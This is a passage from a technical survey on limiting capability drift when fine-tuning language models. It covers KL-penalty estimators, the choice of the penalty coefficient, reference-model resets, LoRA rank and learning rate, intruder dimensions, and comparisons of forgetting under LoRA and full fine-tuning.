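| K3 | 1/ρ − 1 + ln ρ | Yes | Wrong gradient | Gradient of the forward KL for each token |

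These gradient results hold when the samples come from the current policy. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually has lower variance than K1. But the lower variance depends on the policy staying close to the reference model. For the best policy at β = 1 in the example, the standard deviation is 0.26 for K3 and 0.77 for K1. At β = 0.5, it is 1.78 for K3 and 1.01 for K1, because response A has become rare and gives a K3 value of 10 whenever it is sampled.

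An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights alters both the value of the estimate on each sample and which samples the policy produces, but automatic differentiation of the loss captures only the first effect. For K1, the gradient from this first effect averages to zero, because raising one response's probability must lower others. K3 is K1 plus a term that averages to zero and is included only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show that the whole pull towards the reference model comes from this extra term. They found loss terms of this kind in widely used open-source libraries and in the pseudocode for GRPO. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) also finds that the usual loss terms are biased and derives corrected ones.

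Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the consequences in verifiable-reward RL by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K1 in the loss was often unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K3 in the loss, the GRPO choice, was stable, but K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05 its relative advantage for Qwen was 6 percent on maths and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. For Llama it was 16 and 4 percent respectively, so the results support K1 in the reward more firmly than they support an extra benefit in untrained subjects.

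K3 did not collapse in an older experiment with preference rewards. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) trained LLaMA 7B using PPO and LoRA, with the penalty in the reward and β at 0.02. K3's win rate against an OpenAI model, as judged by other language models, was 49.0 percent, compared with 46.7 for K1 and 48.2 with no penalty. The smaller β and short runs of about 100 steps may explain the difference from Shah and colleagues' result. The win rates are weak evidence of whether the model kept its old abilities.

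In long responses, a separate penalty for each token does not account for how an early token changes all the later ones, so even a correct token-level gradient is only part of the gradient for the whole response. In large training systems, when the samples come from a slightly older policy, none of the simple estimators gives a correct gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese open model, corrects for this by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the current policy to the one that produced the samples. This also reduces K3's most extreme gradients. If a token had a probability of 10 percent under the reference model and has 0.1 percent now, plain K3 in the loss pushes it back up with a weight of about 100. With the correction, the weight for a fresh sample is ln 100, or 4.6. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) offers another fix, which reports the value of K3 but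 uses the gradient of K2.

### Choosing the size of β

Researchers have used values of β from 0.001, for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to 1, the highest that Shah and colleagues tested. These values are not directly comparable, because reward models differ in the spread of their scores and GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Whether the code sums or averages the divergence over tokens matters even more. For a 1,000-token response that diverges by 0.05 nats per token, a β of 0.02 gives a penalty of 1.0 with summing and 0.001 with averaging. A developer who copies β from another recipe needs to copy these conventions too, or run a few short trials with β values spaced by factors of three to ten.

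Sometimes no value of the penalty coefficient β works well. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with verifiable rewards until its score on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, peaked. They then continued from that checkpoint with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. The three smaller values only delayed the score's later decline. A β of 1 prevented the decline, but the score stopped improving. Raising β cut the reverse KL sharply while the forward KL fell much more slowly, as one would expect if the policy were abandoning some of the reference model's solution methods. They got better results when they removed the penalty and added one correct response from the reference model to every group of samples.

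### Updating or removing the reference model

The reference model does not have to be the starting model. Huang and colleagues used their best checkpoint, because penalising divergence from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly. Some recipes also reset the reference model to the current policy at intervals, so that an old reference does not limit improvement during a long run.

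Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty, and the logged divergence understates how far the model has moved from its starting point. In the three-response example, suppose the model is trained to the optimum at β = 1, then made the new reference model and trained to the optimum again at β = 1. Each response's weight is now $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)}$, which is the optimum for β = 0.5 with the original reference model. The logged divergence would be 0.32 nats in the first round and 0.18 in the second, while the true divergence from the starting model is 0.92. In general, $n$ rounds trained to the optimum at a given β give the same result as one round at β/$n$. A developer who wants to keep the starting model's abilities should keep measuring divergence from that model after each reset.

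Other methods, such as SimPO and ORPO, remove the reference model from the loss. One argument for doing so is that the reference model may favour the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reference model assigns the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one, and training has reduced this ratio to about 2.7. The policy still favours the rejected response, but it has improved so much relative to the reference model that, at β = 1, DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12. A loss without a reference model would give it 0.73. On a popular preference dataset, the reference model favoured the rejected response in about 45 percent of pairs, even when it had already been trained with SimPO.

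Their own method, HyPO, uses the reference model where it agrees with the label and treats it as neutral where it disagrees. On chat benchmarks, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41 percent over DPO, and they report that performance on a range of other tasks held up. Such gains deserve some caution because, in the study of company filings, Yuan cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

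Removing the reference model makes drift harder to limit. The loss then no longer compares the policy with the starting model, so only the data, the learning rate and the length of training restrict how far the policy moves. Saving memory is a weak reason to remove it in DPO, because developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and store them.

### Why many verifiable-reward recipes drop the penalty

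*DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and maths problems, omits it because the policy and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps a penalty but varies its strength by domain, and its developers found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

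In RLHF, the penalty guards against the model exploiting errors in the reward model. These recipes can do without it because they check the final answer with a program, which is much harder to fool. This reason does not apply to preference fine-tuning. The recipes are also not evidence that old abilities survive without the penalty. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B from near zero to 50 percent on AIME 2024, but its experiments are on maths, and its breakdown of the gains does not include the effect of removing the penalty.

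Dropping the penalty can also make training less stable. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a sequence. Those experiments trained models from scratch and penalised divergence from the policy that produced the samples, so they are evidence about stability, not forgetting. Shah and colleagues also found that training without a penalty was unstable when the samples came from policies several updates old, while using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it. Regular resets of the reference model could close the gap between the two.

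### What the penalty cannot do

The penalty acts only on the training prompts, but divergence on those prompts helps predict forgetting elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that KL divergence on the new task predicted how much performance fell on old tasks, whichever method was used. Lambert reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores also fell as later fine-tuning on school maths problems moved models further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

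Although divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting well, penalising it does not necessarily prevent forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) added a reverse KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on financial and scientific questions, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring the old abilities. In contrast, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that a suitable coefficient nearly eliminated forgetting in supervised LoRA training, though it somewhat reduced learning. Combining the penalty with replay worked best. The first study left the update unconstrained and the second used an adapter, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither study used preference training.

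A penalty that adds up divergence over tokens also gives no extra weight to the tokens that matter. Changing one important number from 90 percent right to 90 percent wrong adds 1.76 nats, as calculated earlier, which reduces the reward by 0.035 at β = 0.02. If training also makes the model open 90 percent of its replies with "Sure!", up from 1 percent in the reference model, that harmless habit adds 3.8 nats, more than twice as much.

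*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this problem precise for tasks with checkable answers. Let $q$ be the probability of a correct response, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be a model's distributions over its correct and its incorrect responses. The forward KL then splits into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi_\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{ref}} \| q_\theta) + q_{\mathrm{ref}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi^+_\theta) + (1-q_{\mathrm{ref}})\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-_{\mathrm{ref}} \| \pi^-_\theta)$$

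The KL divergence between the reference model and the policy can be split into three parts. The first, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\mathrm{ref}} \| q_\theta)$, compares their chances of being right or wrong, so penalising it holds the policy to the reference model's accuracy. Penalising the second preserves the variety of the reference model's correct answers, and penalising the third preserves its mistakes. Because only the variety of correct answers is worth keeping, the proposed method, CoKL, penalises the second part alone, using a stored set of correct responses from the reference model. In verifiable-reward RL, CoKL balanced learning and retention better than existing KL penalties.

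How much the other two parts reduce accuracy depends on β and on the direction of the KL. If the reference model is right 30 percent of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy under a reverse penalty is right only 76 percent of the time at β = 0.5, but over 99.9 percent at β = 0.1. Under a forward penalty at β = 0.1, the best policy is right 93 percent of the time. Applying CoKL to preferences would require a cut-off on the reward model's score as a proxy for correctness, so errors in that score would affect which responses count as worth keeping.

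### Reading the training logs

A badly chosen β leaves signs in the logs, and so does a faulty estimator.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| KL stays near zero; reward and held-out scores barely move | β too high | Lower β |
| KL and training reward keep climbing while held-out scores fall | β too low, or too many steps | Raise β or stop earlier |
| The average KL estimate sinks below zero and gradients grow | K1 in the loss | Move K1 to the reward, or use K2 |
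| Sudden spikes in the gradient | K3 on tokens that have become rare | Use the corrected K3, or K2 |
| The DPO gap widens while the chosen response becomes less likely | Likelihood displacement | Add a retention term or shorten training |

A β that is too low is easy to miss because the training curves look healthy. In Huang and colleagues' run without a penalty, training reward and response length rose steadily while the validation score fell. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports the two estimator faults in models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. K1 in the loss pushed the KL estimate far below zero, although a true KL is never negative, and K3 produced severe gradient spikes.

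Some code, such as the AlpacaFarm library, hides the first of these faults by replacing negative K1 values with zero. This also inflates the estimate, raising the average from 0.92 to 1.11 nats in the three-response example at β = 0.5. Logging the raw value avoids both problems. For DPO, the logs should show the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, since the gap alone doesn't show whether the chosen response is becoming more or less likely.

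## How low-rank adapters restrict the update

A KL penalty discourages some changes but still lets training alter any weight, whereas LoRA rules some changes out by training only a small addition to frozen weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021) to reduce the computing resources fine-tuning needs, not to limit drift. The restriction still allows many changes, and whether LoRA also limits drift depends on what those changes are.

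### The formula

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. LoRA replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $d$ or $k$, and α is a constant the developer picks. Training changes only $A$ and $B$.

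$A$ starts with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially gives exactly the same outputs as the starting model. The two matrices can't both start at zero, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other and neither would ever change. After training, developers can add the product to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can also keep the adapter separate and switch it off to restore the original model exactly. If the adapter started from the reference model, one copy of the large weights can serve as both policy and reference, which avoids much of the extra memory that a KL penalty requires.

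A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable weights, or 0.4 percent as many. A rank-1 adapter has 8,192, and a rank-2,048 adapter has as many as the matrix itself.

Matrices without an adapter stay frozen, but their outputs can still change because an adapter in an early layer alters the inputs to every later layer.

### Few directions, any size

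Write $b_i$ for the columns of $B$ and $a_i$ for the rows of $A$. Leaving out the factor α/$r$, the adapter adds this to the output:

$$BAx = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i \cdot x)$$

Each term adds $b_i$ to the output, scaled by the dot product of $a_i$ and the input. A rank-1 adapter can therefore change the output only along the direction of $b_1$, and it has no effect on inputs orthogonal to $a_1$. A rank-8 adapter has eight such output directions, while full fine-tuning of the same matrix has 4,096.

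The formula doesn't limit the lengths of these vectors. If $b_1$ becomes 100 times longer, the change becomes 100 times larger, but its rank is still 1. If $a_1$ aligns with a component that nearly all inputs share, the adapter adds almost the same vector whatever the prompt. A rank-1 adapter trained at a high learning rate can therefore alter behaviour greatly, including on prompts unrelated to the training data.

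In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They adjusted only 13 numbers, each of which sets the size of a fixed pattern of weight changes. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, so the training perhaps drew out an ability the model already had. An update that small could presumably suppress an ability too, so training very few parameters may not prevent capability drift.

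Small updates can also severely damage a model. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on maths using several kinds of rank-32 adapter, again with verifiable rewards. Standard LoRA raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 42.5 percent. PiSSA, a variant that starts $A$ and $B$ from the dominant directions of the original matrix, ended at 0.2 percent with the same rank and learning rate.

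### A bound that grows with rank

There is a theoretical argument that low rank limits drift by itself. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, study a single layer that makes yes-or-no predictions, and ask how far training can move those predictions on a new input. If no log-probability changes by more than μ, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\mu e^{\mu}$. They then bound μ using the starting values of the adapter, $A_0$ and $B_0$, and the distances that training moved them:

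$$\mu(r) = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A higher rank raises the upper bound on the divergence.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Besides the single layer and the binary labels, it uses plain gradient descent, random inputs and a first-order approximation that holds only while the policy is close to its starting point. It also starts both $A$ and $B$ at random values, whereas standard LoRA starts $B$ at zero. Rottman and colleagues offer the result as intuition, not a guarantee for real models, where many layers can amplify a small early change.

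Even where all the assumptions hold, an upper bound that rises with rank does not show that low rank keeps drift small, because the actual drift can lie anywhere below the bound and the bound at rank 1 may already be too high to be useful. Rottman and colleagues also derive an explicit version, in which $C(2\sqrt r+\sqrt d+\sqrt k)^2$ replaces μ and $C$ grows with the learning rate, the number of steps and the size of the gradients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the squared term is 25,600 at rank 256 and 16,900 at rank 1, but it would still be 16,384 at rank 0, where there is no adapter and nothing can drift.

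The learning rate affects the ceiling much more than the rank does. Suppose $C$ is such that the whole expression equals 1 at rank 1. The ceiling is then 2.7 nats at rank 1. Raising the rank to 256 increases it to 6.9 nats, while doubling the learning rate at rank 1 increases it to at least 14.8 nats.

The $\sqrt r$ in μ($r$), which Rottman and colleagues single out as the mechanism, is also unnecessary. They bound the length of a stretched vector by $\sqrt r$ times the spectral norm times the original length. But the spectral norm is by definition the most the matrix can stretch any vector, so the inequality holds without the $\sqrt r$. Rank then affects the bound only through the starting sizes of $A$ and $B$. The bound is compatible with low rank restraining drift, but it is hardly evidence for it. Their experiments, in which divergence did grow with rank, deserve more weight.

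### Learning rate and α

Hu and colleagues noted that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate with Adam and a suitably scaled initialisation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why. Adam moves each parameter by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. Because $B$ starts at zero, the first changes to the model depend on the product of α, the initial scale of $A$ and the learning rate for $B$. Halving α and doubling that learning rate therefore leaves the early updates the same. Changes to $A$ have almost no effect until $B$ has grown, so the effective learning rate rises during training.

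In sweeps over Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to supervised runs on 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, though the ratio seemed nearer 15 for very short runs. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, applied the tenfold ratio to a 3-billion-parameter model. Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, a rank-1 adapter reached about the same reward as full fine-tuning.

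Many casual comparisons of drift under LoRA and full fine-tuning are misleading. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA. The resulting model tends to drift less, but largely because it has learned less. Full fine-tuning at a tenth of its best learning rate would probably also cause less drift.

The factor of ten also depends on how the adapter is set up. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) analyses how the best learning rate changes with rank under three common conventions.

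| Factor that starts random | Multiplier on $BA$ | Best learning rate as rank rises |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Constant | Falls in proportion to 1/√$r$ |
| $A$ | 1/$r$ | Roughly constant |
| $B$ | 1 | Roughly constant, and close to the best rate for full fine-tuning |

The theory assumes a simplified optimiser and very large matrices, but its predictions broadly matched supervised experiments on several kinds of model and, for the two conventions with a constant best rate, GRPO runs on school maths problems. However, the theory implies that the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning should widen in larger models under the 1/$r$ convention, while Thinking Machines Lab found about the same ratio at every size.

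Many developers set α to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier α/$r$ at 2. Going from rank 8 to rank 128 then requires a quarter of the learning rate. If the learning rate stays the same, each step changes the layer's output by roughly 16 times as much as before, according to the same analysis. An experiment that raises the rank this way may find more drift because it took larger steps. Keeping α fixed mostly removes this problem, at least early in training, because the multiplier then shrinks as 1/$r$.

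The learning rate deserves the most care of all the settings. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran over 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks and found performance far more sensitive to the learning rate than to other settings. None of the experiments used reinforcement learning. With a well-chosen rate, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants proposed to improve on it.

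### How much a rank-1 adapter can learn

Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, rewarding correct answers. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B learned in almost the same way at every rank the lab tried.

They had expected this from a rough estimate of how much information the rewards carry. The policy-gradient methods used for such training give each response a single reward, which carries at most about one bit if the answer is simply marked right or wrong. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of the Llama model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten for each of those bits. Earlier work suggests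 that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, in which case the adapter could hold nearly twenty times as much information as the rewards carried.

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, every token of a demonstration carries information, typically about one bit. A million tokens can therefore hold about three times as much information as all the rewards in that run. Large datasets did exceed the capacity of low-rank adapters, whose learning then slowed compared with full fine-tuning.

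Yin and colleagues were less favourable about rank 1, reporting that very small adapters limit reasoning. However, their main comparison used the same learning rate for every method, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The capacity estimate gives little reason to expect a low rank to limit drift. If a rank-1 adapter can store everything a model can learn from the rewards, it can also store the effects of their flaws, such as a reward model's bias toward hedging. Capacity in bits also limits how many separate things the model can learn, not how much each one changes its behavior. The rule "Always answer in French" takes very few bits to specify, but it can change every response.

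It is also unclear how well the estimate applies to preference training. Although a reward model's score isn't binary, it is still one noisy number per response, so the argument should roughly hold for PPO and GRPO. It is less clear whether it holds for DPO, because each preference label is a single bit but the loss pushes the model towards and away from particular written responses, token by token, as supervised fine-tuning does with demonstrations. Thinking Machines Lab limits the claim to policy-gradient methods.

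### Which layers carry adapters

Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different tokens, and many developers copied them. Thinking Machines Lab found that models learn less well this way than with adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. In supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Using both kinds together was no better than using feed-forward adapters alone. Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on maths.

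The attention matrices can nevertheless hold the result of such training. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), rank-32 attention-only adapters were trained on 100 problems to imitate models already trained with reinforcement learning. They matched those models' accuracy on two maths benchmarks, for four pairs of models. Imitation gives a much richer signal than a reward because the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every token. The difficulty with attention-only adapters is therefore probably finding a good update from rewards alone, rather than representing one.

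Neither result shows that attention-only training protects against capability drift. Its worse learning may come with less drift, but a shorter run would also reduce drift. In Yuan's study, restricting the adapter to a quarter of the layers did not protect routing either.

### Collapse at high ranks

Low rank does not guarantee safety, and raising the rank can cause other problems. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with GRPO on about 5,400 hard maths problems, without a KL penalty or a prior supervised stage. They varied only the rank, keeping α at 32.

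| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Larger batches did not help. Doubling the batch from 64 to 128 lowered the rank 64 result from 73.1 percent to 8.7 percent, and a second seed gave nearly the same figures. But each run made a single pass through the data, so doubling the batch also halved the number of updates. Even rank 8 dropped to 20 percent at a batch of 256. Sampling 16 responses per problem instead of 8 raised the rank 256 result only to 6.6 percent.

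Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. They searched for the best learning rate at each rank, while Kazakov and Javat used one rate throughout and acknowledge that tuning could move the boundary. Chen and colleagues found that, with a 1/$r$ multiplier, training can diverge at rates slightly above the best one. A shared rate that was safe at rank 8 could plausibly have been slightly too high at rank 128, though nobody has tested this explanation. The first two teams also used different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules.

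At a batch size of 256, the runs at rank 64 and above stayed near zero throughout training, so the collapse there was a failure to learn the task rather than forgetting. Kazakov and Javat did not test unrelated abilities. Most preference fine-tuning also starts from a model that can already follow instructions, so the same boundary may not apply.

Their measurements show that an update's nominal rank is only a loose guide to how many directions it uses. They calculated the effective rank, which is $n$ if the change is spread evenly over $n$ directions and lower if a few directions dominate. At a batch size of 64, the effective rank was 4.7 for rank 8, 13.8 for rank 64 and 18.0 for rank 256, so raising the nominal rank 32-fold increased the effective rank less than fourfold. Effective rank did not predict success either, since the rank-256 model collapsed while the rank-64 model, which had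 a lower effective rank, worked.

### Intruder dimensions

A change concentrated in a few directions has to be large in each of them. This can alter the weights in a way that full fine-tuning usually doesn't. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) call the result intruder dimensions.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a size called a singular value. The parts with the largest singular values contribute most to what the matrix does. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the directions with the ten largest singular values after fine-tuning and compared each with all the directions of the original matrix. They counted a direction as an intruder if even its best match fell below a similarity threshold.

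Suppose that the tenth-largest singular value in the original matrix is 5. An update of size 10 in one new direction enters the top ten. An update with the same total squared size spread evenly over 100 new directions has size 1 in each, far too small to enter the top ten. This is a simplification, because real updates overlap with existing directions, but the experiments fit it. In LLaMA2-7B after supervised training on code or maths, adapters produced such intruders at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on maths also produced none.

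Intruder directions appear to cause forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 maths model and shrank the largest intruder in each matrix to 30 percent of its size. This undid a third of the rise in loss on pretraining-style text and lowered accuracy on the maths test by only 0.1 percent. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse. In RoBERTa, a small older model, the number of intruders correlated with forgetting across learning rates (rank correlation 0.97), and at high rates LoRA could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The correlation was weaker in LLaMA2-7B, at 0.59.

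The choice of α also affects forgetting. With α fixed at 8, models trained with adapters of every rank had intruder dimensions and forgot more than with α set to twice the rank, although accuracy on the target task was equal. Thinking Machines Lab found a fixed α of 32 adequate, but it judged settings by how well the model learned, which would not reveal extra forgetting. Chen and colleagues' results imply that developers who follow Shuttleworth and colleagues in scaling α with the rank should also lower the learning rate at high ranks.

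All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so it is not yet known how many intruders preference training creates. This is most important to check in pipelines with several rounds of preference training. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, every task added new intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning.

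## Choosing between adapters and full fine-tuning

A model trained with LoRA may keep more of its old abilities simply because it has learned less. A fair comparison with full fine-tuning must therefore measure how well each method preserves other abilities when both have improved the model by the same amount on the target. Few studies make this comparison, and most of them use supervised fine-tuning rather than preference fine-tuning.

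### An early result from PPO

The best-known evidence from preference training comes from the PPO experiments of Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) on LLaMA 7B. They trained rank-8 adapters, amounting to about 0.2 percent of the parameters, on the attention matrices. They compared the result with a published AlpacaFarm model trained by PPO with full fine-tuning from the same supervised starting point. Win rates are again against an older OpenAI model, over 805 instructions. To measure factual precision, each model also wrote biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker calculated the share of correct claims.

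| Model | Win rate (%) | Factual precision (%) | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 37.0 | 39.7 | 121 |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7 | 34.5 | 248 |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5 | 39.4 | 171 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2 | 38.4 | 218 |

The two models trained with a penalty have nearly the same win rate, so they can be compared at roughly equal gain, and LoRA kept almost 5 points more factual precision. Part of that gap may come from length, since a longer biography has to include more obscure facts. But LoRA without the penalty wrote nearly as much as the fully fine-tuned model and was still 4 points more precise. Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives a rough estimate that about 37 percent of the claims this LoRA model added to the starting model's total were correct, compared with 29 percent for full fine-tuning.

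The comparison has other weaknesses. The published model was a single checkpoint trained for the equivalent of 40 steps in the LoRA set-up, while the LoRA models trained for 100. Biographies also test only factual precision, and a model could keep that while losing its ability to translate or code.

Sun and colleagues suggested that freezing most of the weights already restrains the policy, so LoRA might not need a KL penalty. Testing this requires a full fine-tuning run without the penalty, which they lacked the hardware to do. In their measurements, LoRA did not keep the policy close to the starting model. Divergence rose throughout training in every configuration, and by step 180 it was about six times as high without the penalty as with the standard one. The win rate barely fell, but it is a poor measure of the model's other capabilities.

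### Does LoRA forget less, or only learn less?

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, using either at least about 100,000 instruction examples or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, choosing the rate at which it learned best. To measure forgetting, they averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

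LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, and lower ranks caused less than higher ones. But Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so they also plotted learning against forgetting for training runs of different lengths. In that comparison, whether LoRA offered a better tradeoff depended on the subject.

| Training data | Best target score, full fine-tuning (%) | Best target score, LoRA at rank 256 (%) | Better trade-off |
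|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | LoRA, at scores both reach |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | LoRA |
| Maths, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | Similar at first, then full fine-tuning |
| Maths, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | Full fine-tuning |

The strongest evidence for LoRA comes from training on code instructions. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the target task. It also forgot less than full fine-tuning, with or without weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training. But at rank 16, a common choice, LoRA scored only 35.8 percent on the coding test after four passes through the data. Although it retained more at that rank, this is little evidence of how retention would compare if both methods had improved equally on the target task.

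Liu, Wang and Zhang replied in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026). Biderman and colleagues had compared training runs of different lengths, but at only one learning rate for each method. Liu and colleagues also varied the learning rate and collected checkpoints from every run. In supervised fine-tuning of GPT-2, a small older model, they found that for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B trained on maths. When they kept only the learning rate that produced the most learning, they reproduced the earlier result, so the two papers' data agree. Like LoRA, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate learns less and forgets less.

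A short calculation shows why the learning rate matters so much. Liu and colleagues assume that pretraining ended near a minimum of its loss, where the gradient is close to zero. Forgetting, measured as the rise in that loss, then depends on the curvature:

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss. Suppose that training moves the weights a distance $s$ in one direction, that the gain on the target is $as$, and that the curvature in that direction is $h$. Forgetting is then $hs^2/2$, and at a gain of $g$ it equals

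$$F(g) \approx \frac{h}{2a^2}\,g^2$$

Under these assumptions, a run that gains 20 percent less forgets 36 percent less, even if the method is otherwise unchanged. One method is better than another only if its updates have a lower $h/a^2$, meaning less damage for the same gain. Lowering the learning rate mainly reduces $s$, while restricting the rank changes the direction of the update and could raise or lower $h/a^2$. This is only a rough guide, because real training doesn't follow a straight line and a particular ability may not be at a minimum as the pretraining loss is.

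Liu and colleagues' result also has limits. Their test at 7 billion parameters used the same maths instructions on which Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning better. They trained GPT-2 on code but not the larger model, although code was where LoRA had looked best. Full fine-tuning also did best with the optimiser used in pretraining, which was AdamW for Llama 2, and forgot more for the same learning with other optimisers. Among the adapters, higher ranks generally had the better trade-off, which weakens the idea that a low rank itself protects against forgetting.

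Shuttleworth and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. They trained RoBERTa to equal accuracy with both methods, and LoRA still caused less forgetting at the settings used for their main comparison. But equal accuracy only loosely matches the two runs, because accuracy on an easy task soon levels off while the weights can keep changing. A gentler full fine-tuning run might have reached the same accuracy with less forgetting.

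### What an unmatched comparison can hide

The difference in forgetting can be large when both methods use the same learning rate. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT, another small, older model, on four classification tasks in a row. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with rank-8 LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model was still more accurate after all four tasks, at 64.5 percent against 59.5.

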